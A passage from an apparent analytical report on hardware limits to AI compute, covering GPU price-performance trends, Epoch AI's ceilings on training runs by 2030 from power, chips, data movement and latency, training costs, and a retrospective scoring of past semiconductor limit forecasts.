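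Physics allows far more than any of this. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass were converted to energy for computing. That limit is more than 35 orders of magnitude above the speed of an H100, too far away to be useful for forecasting chips.

### A ceiling on GPU speed, forecast in 2022

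Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast for Epoch AI that GPU performance, not counting tensor cores, will level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second between 2027 and 2035. In their model, transistors stop shrinking first, with a median date of 2030. Designers then fit in more cores by making each one simpler, until about 2033, when the cores can't get any simpler without losing speed.

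GPUs have already entered the range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, reached 1.05 × 10¹⁴ in January 2025, and its Rubin data-centre GPU of 2026 reaches about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. Growth has also slowed. The RTX 4090 of 2022 was 2.3 times as fast as the card it replaced, but the RTX 5090 was only 1.27 times as fast as the RTX 4090, a gain of about 11% a year.

This seems to support the forecast, but the reason for the slowdown is different. In the model, cores get simpler over time. The simplest cores in GPUs used for machine learning had about 2.4 million transistors each. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and 16,896 such cores, or 4.7 million transistors per core. Nvidia has been using its transistors for tensor cores and memory because AI customers care about those. Ordinary 32-bit speed could level off in the forecast range simply because few buyers want more of it.

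The 0.7-nanometre limit on transistor size is also less restrictive than it looks. The forecast measures size by node names, so manufacturers could sell a "0.7 nm" process without making anything that small.

Epoch AI mistakenly converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and a card that lasts three years. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²² in three years, so if it costs $1,000, each dollar buys only 10¹⁹. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu originally wanted to forecast performance per dollar, the quantity that AI forecasters need, but found prices too hard to estimate.

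### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers claims that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and treats six later gains as one-off features: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He bases this claim on the argument that moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does. After 4-bit numbers, he argues, designers can only trade memory use against computing speed.

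The claim about 2018 is wrong. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every GPU at 32 bits, so the gains it shows don't come from using shorter numbers. In Ponce's chart of this series, the best GPU available rises from about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, or 39% a year, and the steepest part comes after 2017. The last point somewhat overstates the trend because it is an AMD card that reaches its peak only when it can issue two operations at once, which many programs don't allow.

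Data-centre GPUs improved too. The table compares Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit precision, excluding the doubling in throughput from skipping zeros. All of them have tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. The last column is based on Epoch AI's price estimates in constant dollars.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
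|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 400 W | 0.8 × 10¹² | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,200 W | 2.1 × 10¹² | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.55 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | | | |

From the A100 to the GB200, performance per dollar and operations per joule both rose by a factor of about 2.7 in four and a half years. That is roughly 25% a year, well below the 40% that forecasters often assume.

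The GB300 fits Dettmers's account better. Epoch AI puts it at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, not 1.55. Epoch AI compares chips with different number formats by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits, so the GB300's unusual speed at 4 bits raises its score. For 16-bit work, it is no faster than the GB200 and costs more. Rubin also gains more at 4 bits than at 16. It is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 4-bit training.

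Epoch AI's figure for the whole market is higher than 25%. Weighted by what customers bought, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and someone who checked then could have concluded that GPUs had stalled. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300. Three years cover little more than one change of GPU generation, so the 49% is a weak basis for a long extrapolation.

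Google's chips have also kept improving. Google Cloud measured five times as many operations in actual use on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, as on the TPU v5p of 2023. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes Google's figure of 124% more performance per watt for the training chip that follows Ironwood, though number formats with fewer bits may account for part of that gain.

Dettmers also expected rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, but they hadn't by November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The first measure also counts memory and the links between chips, so complete systems improved faster than their peak arithmetic.

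According to Together AI, Dan Fu replied that leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. Epoch AI puts the range for AI training at 20% to 70%. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would multiply the useful work by 3.5. Adding 4-bit training, which Nvidia measured as 1.9 times faster, would bring the total gain to about 6.7 times, not far short of the tenfold gain Fu expects. But a developer can get these gains only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. The two debated the point again in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused.

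Dettmers is probably right that changing number formats can yield little further gain. That makes 25% a year a safer assumption than 40% or 49% for extrapolating improvements in the hardware itself, and even the 25% came partly from larger packages and more power.

Prices could still fall faster than that, because Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, largely because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices instead of Nvidia's. Stronger competition could therefore keep price-performance rising for several years after chips stop improving.

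## Ceilings on the largest training runs

A developer whose training run is too big for one chip can spread it over many. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). A single H100 would have needed more than 3,000 years. A stall in chip speed therefore doesn't cap training compute by itself. The size of a run also depends on how much electricity and how many chips a developer can get, how fast data moves between the chips, and how long each training step takes. Estimates from 2024 put the resulting ceilings between about 10²⁸ and 10³² FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

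### The 2024 forecast for 2030

When Epoch AI's study appeared, training compute was growing about fourfold a year and the largest runs took around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch asked whether such a run would be technically feasible and mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for it. For each constraint, Epoch chose low, middle and high values for inputs such as the growth of the power supply, drew combinations at random and calculated the largest run each combination allowed.

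| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per step | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

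Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible under all the constraints combined, just enough to continue the trend until 2030. Power would likely be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The estimate for data has the widest range because nobody knows how much images and video can replace text. That range excludes text generated by AI models.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1. Its chips needed 27 megawatts, at 1,700 watts each including cooling and networking. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw

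27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts,

or about 6 gigawatts. A later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030.

A developer who can't get that much power at one site can connect several. Even a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres would add only 110 milliseconds to each model update, which would still allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days.

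### The forecast against 2026

The total computing power of the AI chips made each year has grown at a rate in the upper half of the range Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors made each year to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each processor to become 44% faster a year, so the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is close to the 1.6 × 1.44 ≈ 2.3 times a year implied by TSMC's plan to expand advanced packaging by 60% a year, so packaging has probably grown about as fast as planned.

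The study also correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than wafers, as the main bottlenecks in chip production. At the time, memory suppliers were nearly sold out until 2026, and the shortage now looks likely to last through 2027.

The power supply has grown faster than the study assumed. Its central projection was that US AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, or 47% a year. The white paper's 2025 estimate of 5 gigawatts was close to that projection. But the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient over that year, their power use grew by a factor of about 1.9. Much of that growth must have been in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022.

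Epoch AI seems to have overestimated how much of the supply a single run would use. It assumed that the largest company would hold a third of AI capacity and devote 80% of that to one run, or 26% of the total. It has since estimated that AI power use splits about equally between training, experiments and running finished models, and that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute. If a company held 15% of the total and used a third of that for one run, the run would use 5% of the total, and the ceilings on power and chips would be about a fifth as high.

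Even so, chip supply has not limited the size of the largest known runs. By the study's estimate, the 2 million H100s expected to ship in 2024 could support a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times as large as Grok 4's. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half.

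### Why chips sit idle when the work is split too finely

Adding chips helps only if each chip has enough computation to do between exchanges of data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how this limits the size of a three-month run.

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each multiplication can be pictured as a block, with the amount of text along one side and the two dimensions of the weights along the others. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, and the data that a chip has to move is proportional to its surface. For a cube with sides of length d,

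arithmetic ÷ data moved = d³ ÷ 3d² = d ÷ 3.

Splitting the cube among eight chips halves every side. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but must still move a quarter of the data, so it does half as much arithmetic for each number it moves. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications of 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte from memory, so it needs blocks about 900 numbers on a side to stay busy. Links between servers are much slower than memory, so work split across servers needs far larger blocks.

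Developers can also assign different layers of the model to different groups of chips. The later groups then have to wait for the first results to reach them. With P groups, and a batch of text cut into m pieces, the share of time that chips sit idle is

(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m).

With eight groups and eight pieces, chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, they are idle 10% of the time, but each piece is smaller, which brings back the problem of small blocks. Newer schedules can remove all the idle time, but they also need many pieces.

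A larger run needs more chips to finish in three months, so the blocks shrink unless the model's width or the amount of text per batch grows fast enough. In the simulations, H100s fell below 80% of their normal efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because an H100 server does arithmetic three times as fast as an A100 server but exchanges data with other servers only twice as fast.

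Beyond this threshold, extra chips still speed up training, but each one contributes less. Faster links raise the threshold. If every H100 could communicate at the speed then available only within an eight-GPU server, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁹. If delays were also ten times shorter, it would be 5 × 10³¹. Nvidia's newest racks already connect 72 GPUs with such links.

### The limit set by time per step

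Latency is harder to overcome by buying more hardware. A model learns through a long series of updates. For each one, the chips process a batch of text through all the layers, work backwards through the layers to calculate how the weights should change, and then change them. Each update must finish before the next can start, and within an update each layer has to wait for the one before it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's standard case has 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in each direction. They put the shortest possible time for one multiplication, including communication between chips, at 9 microseconds. The shortest possible update therefore takes

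100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds,

however many chips the developer owns. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can learn from 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for using compute efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, calls for 20 tokens per weight, so the model would have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives

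6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Latency starts to reduce efficiency earlier, at about 3 × 10³⁰. The result is very sensitive to its inputs:

maximum run ∝ (batch size × duration ÷ (layers × delay))²

| Assumption changed | Maximum run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Half as many layers | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds | 2 × 10³³ |
| Layers increase with model size, batch stays the same | 9 × 10²⁹ |

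The last row uses the paper's own rule for how the number of layers grows, which gives about 500 layers for the largest model that could finish in time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept the number at 100 because they expected useful batch sizes to grow at about the same rate as the number of layers, and only the ratio of the two matters.

Batch size is the most important unknown. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but beyond a critical size, extra text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root. Their figure raises the training compute at which H100s lose efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and the latency limit could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world produces in a year.

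As with the lithography forecasts of the 1970s, some of the inputs depend on design choices that few people have yet tried to improve. The delay in sending data between chips has a firmer lower limit, because light takes about a microsecond to travel 200 metres through fibre. Chips at opposite ends of a large data centre can't exchange data much faster than that.

### Delays and prices

The ranges for power and chips describe what suppliers could deliver by 2030, so they are ceilings for that date. The table gives typical lead times from Epoch AI's 2024 study and a later article on how long computing clusters take to build.

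| What a developer needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar power plant | Under 2 years |
| Large electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Large cluster of AI chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Very large data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| US grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

Build times vary a lot. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due to take four to five years. Bigger projects generally take longer, so each tenfold increase in scale could take more time than the one before, which would slow growth even if no ceiling were near.

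Developers can avoid some of the wait by paying for their own power plants. In 2024 a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that building and running the necessary plants would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips become cheaper faster than they become more efficient. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay a large run than to make it unaffordable, at least up to about 100 gigawatts, beyond which the construction would have no precedent.

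### Money may run out first

Budgets could stop growing long before a run reaches the latency limit. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and in September 2024 it rented for about $3.50 an hour. At that rate, a training run costs roughly $2.50 per 10¹⁸ operations.

| Run (FLOP) | Cost at 2024 rental prices |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $240 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | $1.2 billion |
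| 2 × 10²⁸ (H100s lose efficiency) | $49 billion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (the trend in 2030) | $490 billion |
| 2 × 10³¹ (latency limit) | $49 trillion |

If price-performance grows by 25% to 40% a year, these costs will fall by a factor of four to eight between 2024 and 2030. A very rich company could then afford to stay on the trend, but a run at the latency limit would still cost at least $6 trillion.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If Anthropic kept quadrupling its spending each year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would pass $1 trillion a year around early 2029. The whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching that level, so this growth can't last much longer.

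Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they hold most of the supply, Epoch AI notes, they can grow only as fast as total production. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. But the combined computing power of new chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and if that rate continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards it.

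The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as developers run out of natural text. At that pace, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued exponential growth until 2030 more likely. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

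The financial case for larger training runs depends on how much AI earns. Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do much of that work would justify investments of several trillion dollars. Without such earnings, investors are likely to stop funding larger runs before the runs reach physical limits.

### Training runs in late 2026

The largest runs may also be growing more slowly than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing resources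 used to train Claude. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

Grok 4 is the largest known training run, but other developers keep their compute figures secret, so its size is weak evidence about the size of the largest actual run. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's biggest models, Fable and Mythos, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that Anthropic's next large run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

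The table shows how long the largest runs would take to grow from 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to each ceiling, at the growth rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study and at the recent growth rate of new chip capacity.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Growing 4 times a year | Growing 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 to 3.8 years | 4.0 to 5.8 years |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.3 to 5.5 years | 6.5 to 8.3 years |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 7.6 to 8.8 years | 12 to 13 years |

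A ceiling at 2 × 10²⁹ is about 2,000 times higher than the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. Developers under that ceiling could still build more models the size of those Claude models, or improve them with better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models after their initial training has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Anyone who cites a distant ceiling as a reason to expect slow AI progress therefore has to argue that the AI in question needs a run that large.

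Total compute may matter more than the size of the largest run. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 2.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest presumably went to serving customers, experiments and other training. A shortage of chips or power would restrict all of these, including the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even if no single run came near its ceiling.

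## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main forecasts from the previous sections. "Pessimistic" means that the hardware did better than the forecast.

| Forecast | Year | Quantity and value | Key assumption | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead | 1971 | At most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre | Thinner gate oxides fail | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ in 2025 | Pessimistic, 310 to 3,100 times |
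| Moore | 1975 | Components double every two years, not every year | Little empty space left on chips | Every 18 to 24 months | About right |
| Lithography experts | Late 1970s | Optical lithography stops at 1.44 microns | Lens aperture of at most 0.167 | About 0.02 microns | Pessimistic, 70 times |
| Davari, Dennard and Shahidi | 1995 | Threshold voltage stops falling | Leakage grows exponentially | Fast chips still use about one volt | About right |
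| Wulf and McKee | 1995 | Programs stop getting faster in about 2003 | 1% of requests miss the cache | Speed grew 23% a year until 2011 | Pessimistic |
| Charap, Lu and He | 1997 | Disks stop at 36 gigabits per square inch | Existing write heads | Nearly 2,000 | Pessimistic, 50 times |
| Miller and Özaktas | 1997 | Copper networks stop at 1 terabit per second or less | Simple on-off signals | 2,080 | Pessimistic, at least 2,000 times |
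| Agarwal and colleagues | 2000 | Programs at most 7.4 times faster by 2014 | Conventional processor designs | About 90 times | Pessimistic, 12 times |
| Gelsinger | 2001 | 20 to 30 GHz in 2010 | Recent growth continues | 3.6 GHz | Optimistic, 6 to 8 times |
| Industry roadmap | 2001 | Optical lithography ends before 45-nanometre lines | No major invention | About 20 nanometres | Pessimistic, just over 2 times |
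| Industry roadmap | 2001 | A successor such as EUV takes over at 45 nanometres | Suppliers solve its problems in time | EUV arrived several nodes later | Optimistic, over ten years |
| Kryder and Kim | 2009 | Flash stops scaling before 2020 | Cells stay flat | Capacity still doubles every three years | Pessimistic |
| Kryder and Kim | 2009 | 7 terabytes per small disk in 2020 | Past growth continues | Under a third of that density in 2026 | Optimistic, over 3 times |
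| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 2011 | Processors 7.9 times faster by 2024 | Fixed power budget | 9 to 12 times | Slightly pessimistic |

Eleven of the fourteen cases are hardware-limit forecasts. Of those eleven, eight were clearly too pessimistic and three were roughly right. The remaining three cases extended a trend or predicted when a successor would arrive, and all of them were too optimistic.

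The pessimistic errors look much larger, partly because of how they are scored. Once hardware passes a predicted limit, the error grows with every further improvement, while the error in a forecast for 2010 is fixed once 2010 has passed. In the early 1990s, when factories printed features of about half a micron, the 1.44-micron limit was wrong by a factor of only about three.

### Limits that depend on a design

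All eight failed limits rested on something engineers later changed, such as the size of a lens or the shape of a memory cell. Forecasters kept using the same formula for optical lithography, so their limits can be compared directly. In the late 1970s they guessed at the lens, the focus and the quality of the process, and their limit was 70 times too high. The 2001 limit already assumed a perfect process, which left engineers mainly the air under the lens and the number of exposures to change, and it was off by a factor of about two. Some of the improvement is automatic, since a later forecast starts closer to the final result.

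The threshold voltage left engineers far less room. Iwai calculated that lowering it from 300 to 100 millivolts raises leakage about 2,000 times, because leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts. Supply voltage had been hard to lower for decades. By Iwai's figures, gates became a hundred times shorter between 1970 and 2000, but the supply voltage fell only tenfold.

Sometimes a forecaster can calculate how much improvement is left. A vacuum has a dielectric constant of 1, about a quarter of silicon dioxide's, so better insulators could cut the capacitance of a chip's wires by a factor of four at most. Iwai notes that nearly every roadmap edition postponed its targets for this constant, and *The end of CMOS scaling* (Brillouët, 2011) showed the constant levelling off at about 2.2. The roadmap also kept cutting its clock-rate targets, so repeated revisions in one direction are a useful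 warning.

Markov reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, space and algorithms in 2014. He found that engineers can often work around the limits of a particular technology, while limits derived from basic physics are usually too distant to matter. Forecasters therefore seldom have a limit that is both firm and near. For example, two of the limits derived from physics would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 or 600 years, whereas the industry consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years.

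One of the few tight limits Markov identified concerns parallel computing. Processors take up space and signals travel at a finite speed, so adding processors can only speed up a task so much. Ignoring constant factors, a task that takes T steps on one processor needs at least T^(1/3) steps on a flat chip and T^(1/4) in a three-dimensional stack, however many processors share the work. For a task of 10¹² steps, those minimums are 10,000 and 1,000 steps. Stacking therefore relaxes the limit without removing it, and the full gain requires an unlimited number of layers.

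Markov's example of a limit "formulated to be broken" is less convincing. He divided the 193-nanometre wavelength by 2.8 to get a smallest feature of 69 nanometres, then pointed out that chipmakers had gone well below it. But 69 nanometres is the shortest distance at which a pattern can repeat in one exposure. The lines themselves can be half as wide, and no single exposure has gone below that.

Assumptions that can be changed are easier to identify after someone has changed them. Markov knew this history well, yet he wrote that power limits would soon keep 99% of a chip switched off. He also thought specialised circuits would probably end up on older manufacturing processes, but AI chips, which are highly specialised, now use some of the most advanced ones.

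### Workarounds and what they cost

When a limit held, the wider trend often continued by another route, as it did with multicore processors and stacked flash. The last ITRS, quoted in *Looking to the Future* (2024), stated that one scaling method had always taken over where another ended, and that casual observers kept mistaking the change for the end of Moore's law.

This is a fair description of transistor counts, but it leaves out the limitations of each change. Stacking made flash cheaper but not DRAM, and extra cores did little to speed up programs that couldn't be split into parallel tasks.

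The rule also depends on how people define the trend. In 2003 the lithography specialist Chris Mack observed in Semiconductor Digest that the number of transistors per chip was no longer growing at its historical pace. He concluded that Moore's law still held because it was really about transistor size. In his 2015 IEEE Spectrum article *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, he described a third version of the law, in which chips gain new functions such as sensors. AI developers benefit from more or cheaper transistors, but adding a camera to a chip doesn't help them train models.

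### Economic limits usually come first

Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, wrote in 1977 that miniaturisation was "less likely to be limited by the laws of physics" than by those of economics. Mack explained this with a curve of cost against capability. As a technology approaches its physical limit, the cost of each further improvement rises exponentially, so manufacturers stop before reaching it. An innovation creates a second curve, which starts at a higher cost but stays affordable up to a higher capability. Manufacturers should switch where the curves cross. High NA lithography is near such a crossing in 2026, since one exposure costs more than two on an older machine but less than three.

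Economics also helps explain why the early roadmaps underestimated how much features would shrink and overestimated how much chips and wafers would grow.

| Roadmap | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, for 2007 | 100-nanometre features | 68-nanometre half-pitch in 2007 |
| 1993, for 2007 | Logic chips of 1,250 square millimetres | 610 for a very large Nvidia chip in 2016 |
| 1993, for 2007 | Wafers up to 400 millimetres across | Still 300 in 2026 |
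| 1994, for 2010 | 70-nanometre features | 25-nanometre memory chips in 2011 |
| 1994, for 2010 | 64-gigabit DRAM chips | 2-gigabit chips at 25 nanometres in 2011 |

Smaller transistors were cheaper, so they helped almost every buyer, while larger chips and wafers helped fewer. Mack wrote in 2003 that nobody mass-produced 4-gigabit memory chips because there was no mass market for them. Brillouët's slides put the development cost of 450-millimetre wafers at $10 billion to more than $40 billion, compared with about $12 billion for the 300-millimetre generation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reported an industry panel's objection that a larger wafer would save little, because 80% of a wafer's cost came from tools that process it area by area.

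Mack also proposed that the industry follows a learning curve. Features shrink by a constant percentage each time the total area of silicon ever produced doubles, so progress depends on output rather than time. He said cumulative revenue works almost as well as area, which makes the theory easier to check. In *Si-based electronics*, Brillouët (2011) put growth in chip sales at 15% to 17% a year in earlier decades and about 6% more recently. Cumulative revenue doubles about every five years at a steady 16%, and about every twelve at 6%. On Mack's theory, shrinking should therefore eventually slow to less than half its old pace.

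Progress has so far slowed less than that. Half-pitch fell from about 2 microns in 1982 to 68 nanometres in 2007, halving roughly every five years. It has since fallen to about 10.5 nanometres, halving roughly every seven years. Mack was probably right that sales pay for progress, but sales growth alone is a poor guide to how fast progress comes.

Forecasts of economic limits can fail too. A later article in Semiconductor Digest called 193-nanometre light the economic limit for affordable chips, but chipmakers have since adopted EUV. In 2015 Mack suggested that the cost of a transistor might soon start rising, but by SemiAnalysis's estimate it was still falling slightly at the 3 nm node. An economic limit depends on what buyers will pay, and AI has raised that a great deal.

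### Forecasts that change the outcome

Carver Mead, who named Moore's law, called it a "self-fulfilling prophecy more than a law", according to Fortune's *Intel's $10 billion gamble*. Chipmakers worked to stay on the trend because falling behind could ruin them.

Clock speed is a good test of this idea. The 2001 roadmap gave the same companies targets for both density and clock rates. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock rates fell far behind their targets. Shared expectations can speed up work on a solvable problem, but they couldn't eliminate the current leakage that held clock rates back.

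Some warnings prevent the outcome they describe. In 2001 Gelsinger warned that future chips would run too hot to sell unless designers radically changed their approach (The Register, 2001). Designers did change it, so the absence of 5,000-watt processors in 2010 isn't evidence that he was wrong.

The threat of a successor can also push an old technology to improve. Henderson cites research on gas lighting, which improved so much after electric light appeared that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company.

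Belief in a limit could be self-fulfilling if it led companies to move money to a rival technology, and Henderson cites evidence of this inside disk-drive companies. In lithography, the belief did not prove self-fulfilling, even though companies spent large sums on X-rays. Resor recalls a roadmap that put the end of optical lithography six years ahead and was out of date within four years.

### Why the record is hard to read

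Most lists of failed limits come from people whose technology survived. Brillouët, who worked at the silicon chip laboratory CEA-Leti, reviewed claims in *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* that transistors would hit a "showstopper" at 1 micron, then 100 nanometres, then 10. He judged that all had been wrong so far, and his slides cite laboratory transistors with gates 3.8 and 5 nanometres long as evidence. But the 10-nanometre limit may still hold for mass-produced chips.

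Brillouët did record some forecasts that were too optimistic. Researchers promoted resonant tunnelling diodes in the 1980s and single-electron transistors in the 1990s as successors to ordinary transistors, but neither led to complex circuits. He also reproduced a 1975 roadmap covering the years to 1985. Its forecast of 2-micron features in 1981 was nearly right, since Meindl reported 2.0 microns for 1982. Its forecasts that gallium arsenide would replace silicon and that electron beams or X-rays would replace light were wrong.

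People also remember failed forecasts of limits better than correct ones. At an Intel event in 2007, Gelsinger teased Moore for having predicted the death of his own law years earlier, and said that nobody had listened (transcript in Intel, 2007). People don't joke that way about Moore's best forecast of a limit, the slowdown he announced in 1975, because it came true. Most people now know the slower rate, a doubling every two years, as Moore's law.

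An Intel presentation on NIST's website lists "We're hitting the power wall" among supposed barriers. The talk was given after immersion lithography arrived, and by then power had already stopped clock rates from rising.

The cases are not independent either. The late-1970s limit for optical lithography appears in Henderson's history as 1.44 microns, and probably again in Iwai's and Brillouët's lists as the 1-micron barrier. The stalled voltage, the missed clock targets and dark silicon all stem from leakage. The fourteen rows of the first table therefore contain perhaps six or seven separate tests. Two of them come from a roadmap whose editors mixed targets with predictions, which makes the apparent hit rate even less reliable.

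### The case for the pessimists

Pessimists can accept that past forecasts of limits were wrong and still argue that each workaround is harder and more expensive than the one before. Lithography supports this argument. The table uses Mack's figures for 1980 and 2003 and the price and speed of a High NA machine.

| Machine | Price | Silicon exposed per hour | Price per square centimetre of hourly capacity |
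|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $0.5 million | 3,200 cm² | About $150 |
| 2003 | $10 million | 64,000 cm² | About $160 |
| High NA, 2026 | $380 million | 124,000 cm² | About $3,100 |

From 1980 to 2003, the speed and price of lithography machines rose at about the same rate, so each unit of capacity cost about the same. Lines became at least 20 times finer, so the machine cost per feature fell at least 400-fold. Over the next 23 years, lines became about ten times finer, which fits 100 times as many features into the same area, but each unit of capacity became about 20 times as expensive. The machine cost per feature therefore fell only about fivefold. These figures ignore inflation, and they overstate the slowdown for a whole chip because manufacturers use High NA machines only for the finest layers.

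Other savings have run out as well. Mack attributed the long stability of silicon's cost per area to faster machines, larger wafers and better yields (the share of chips that work). Wafers have stopped getting larger. Yields rose from 20–40% in the 1970s to 80–90% in the 1990s, so they can rise by at most another quarter.

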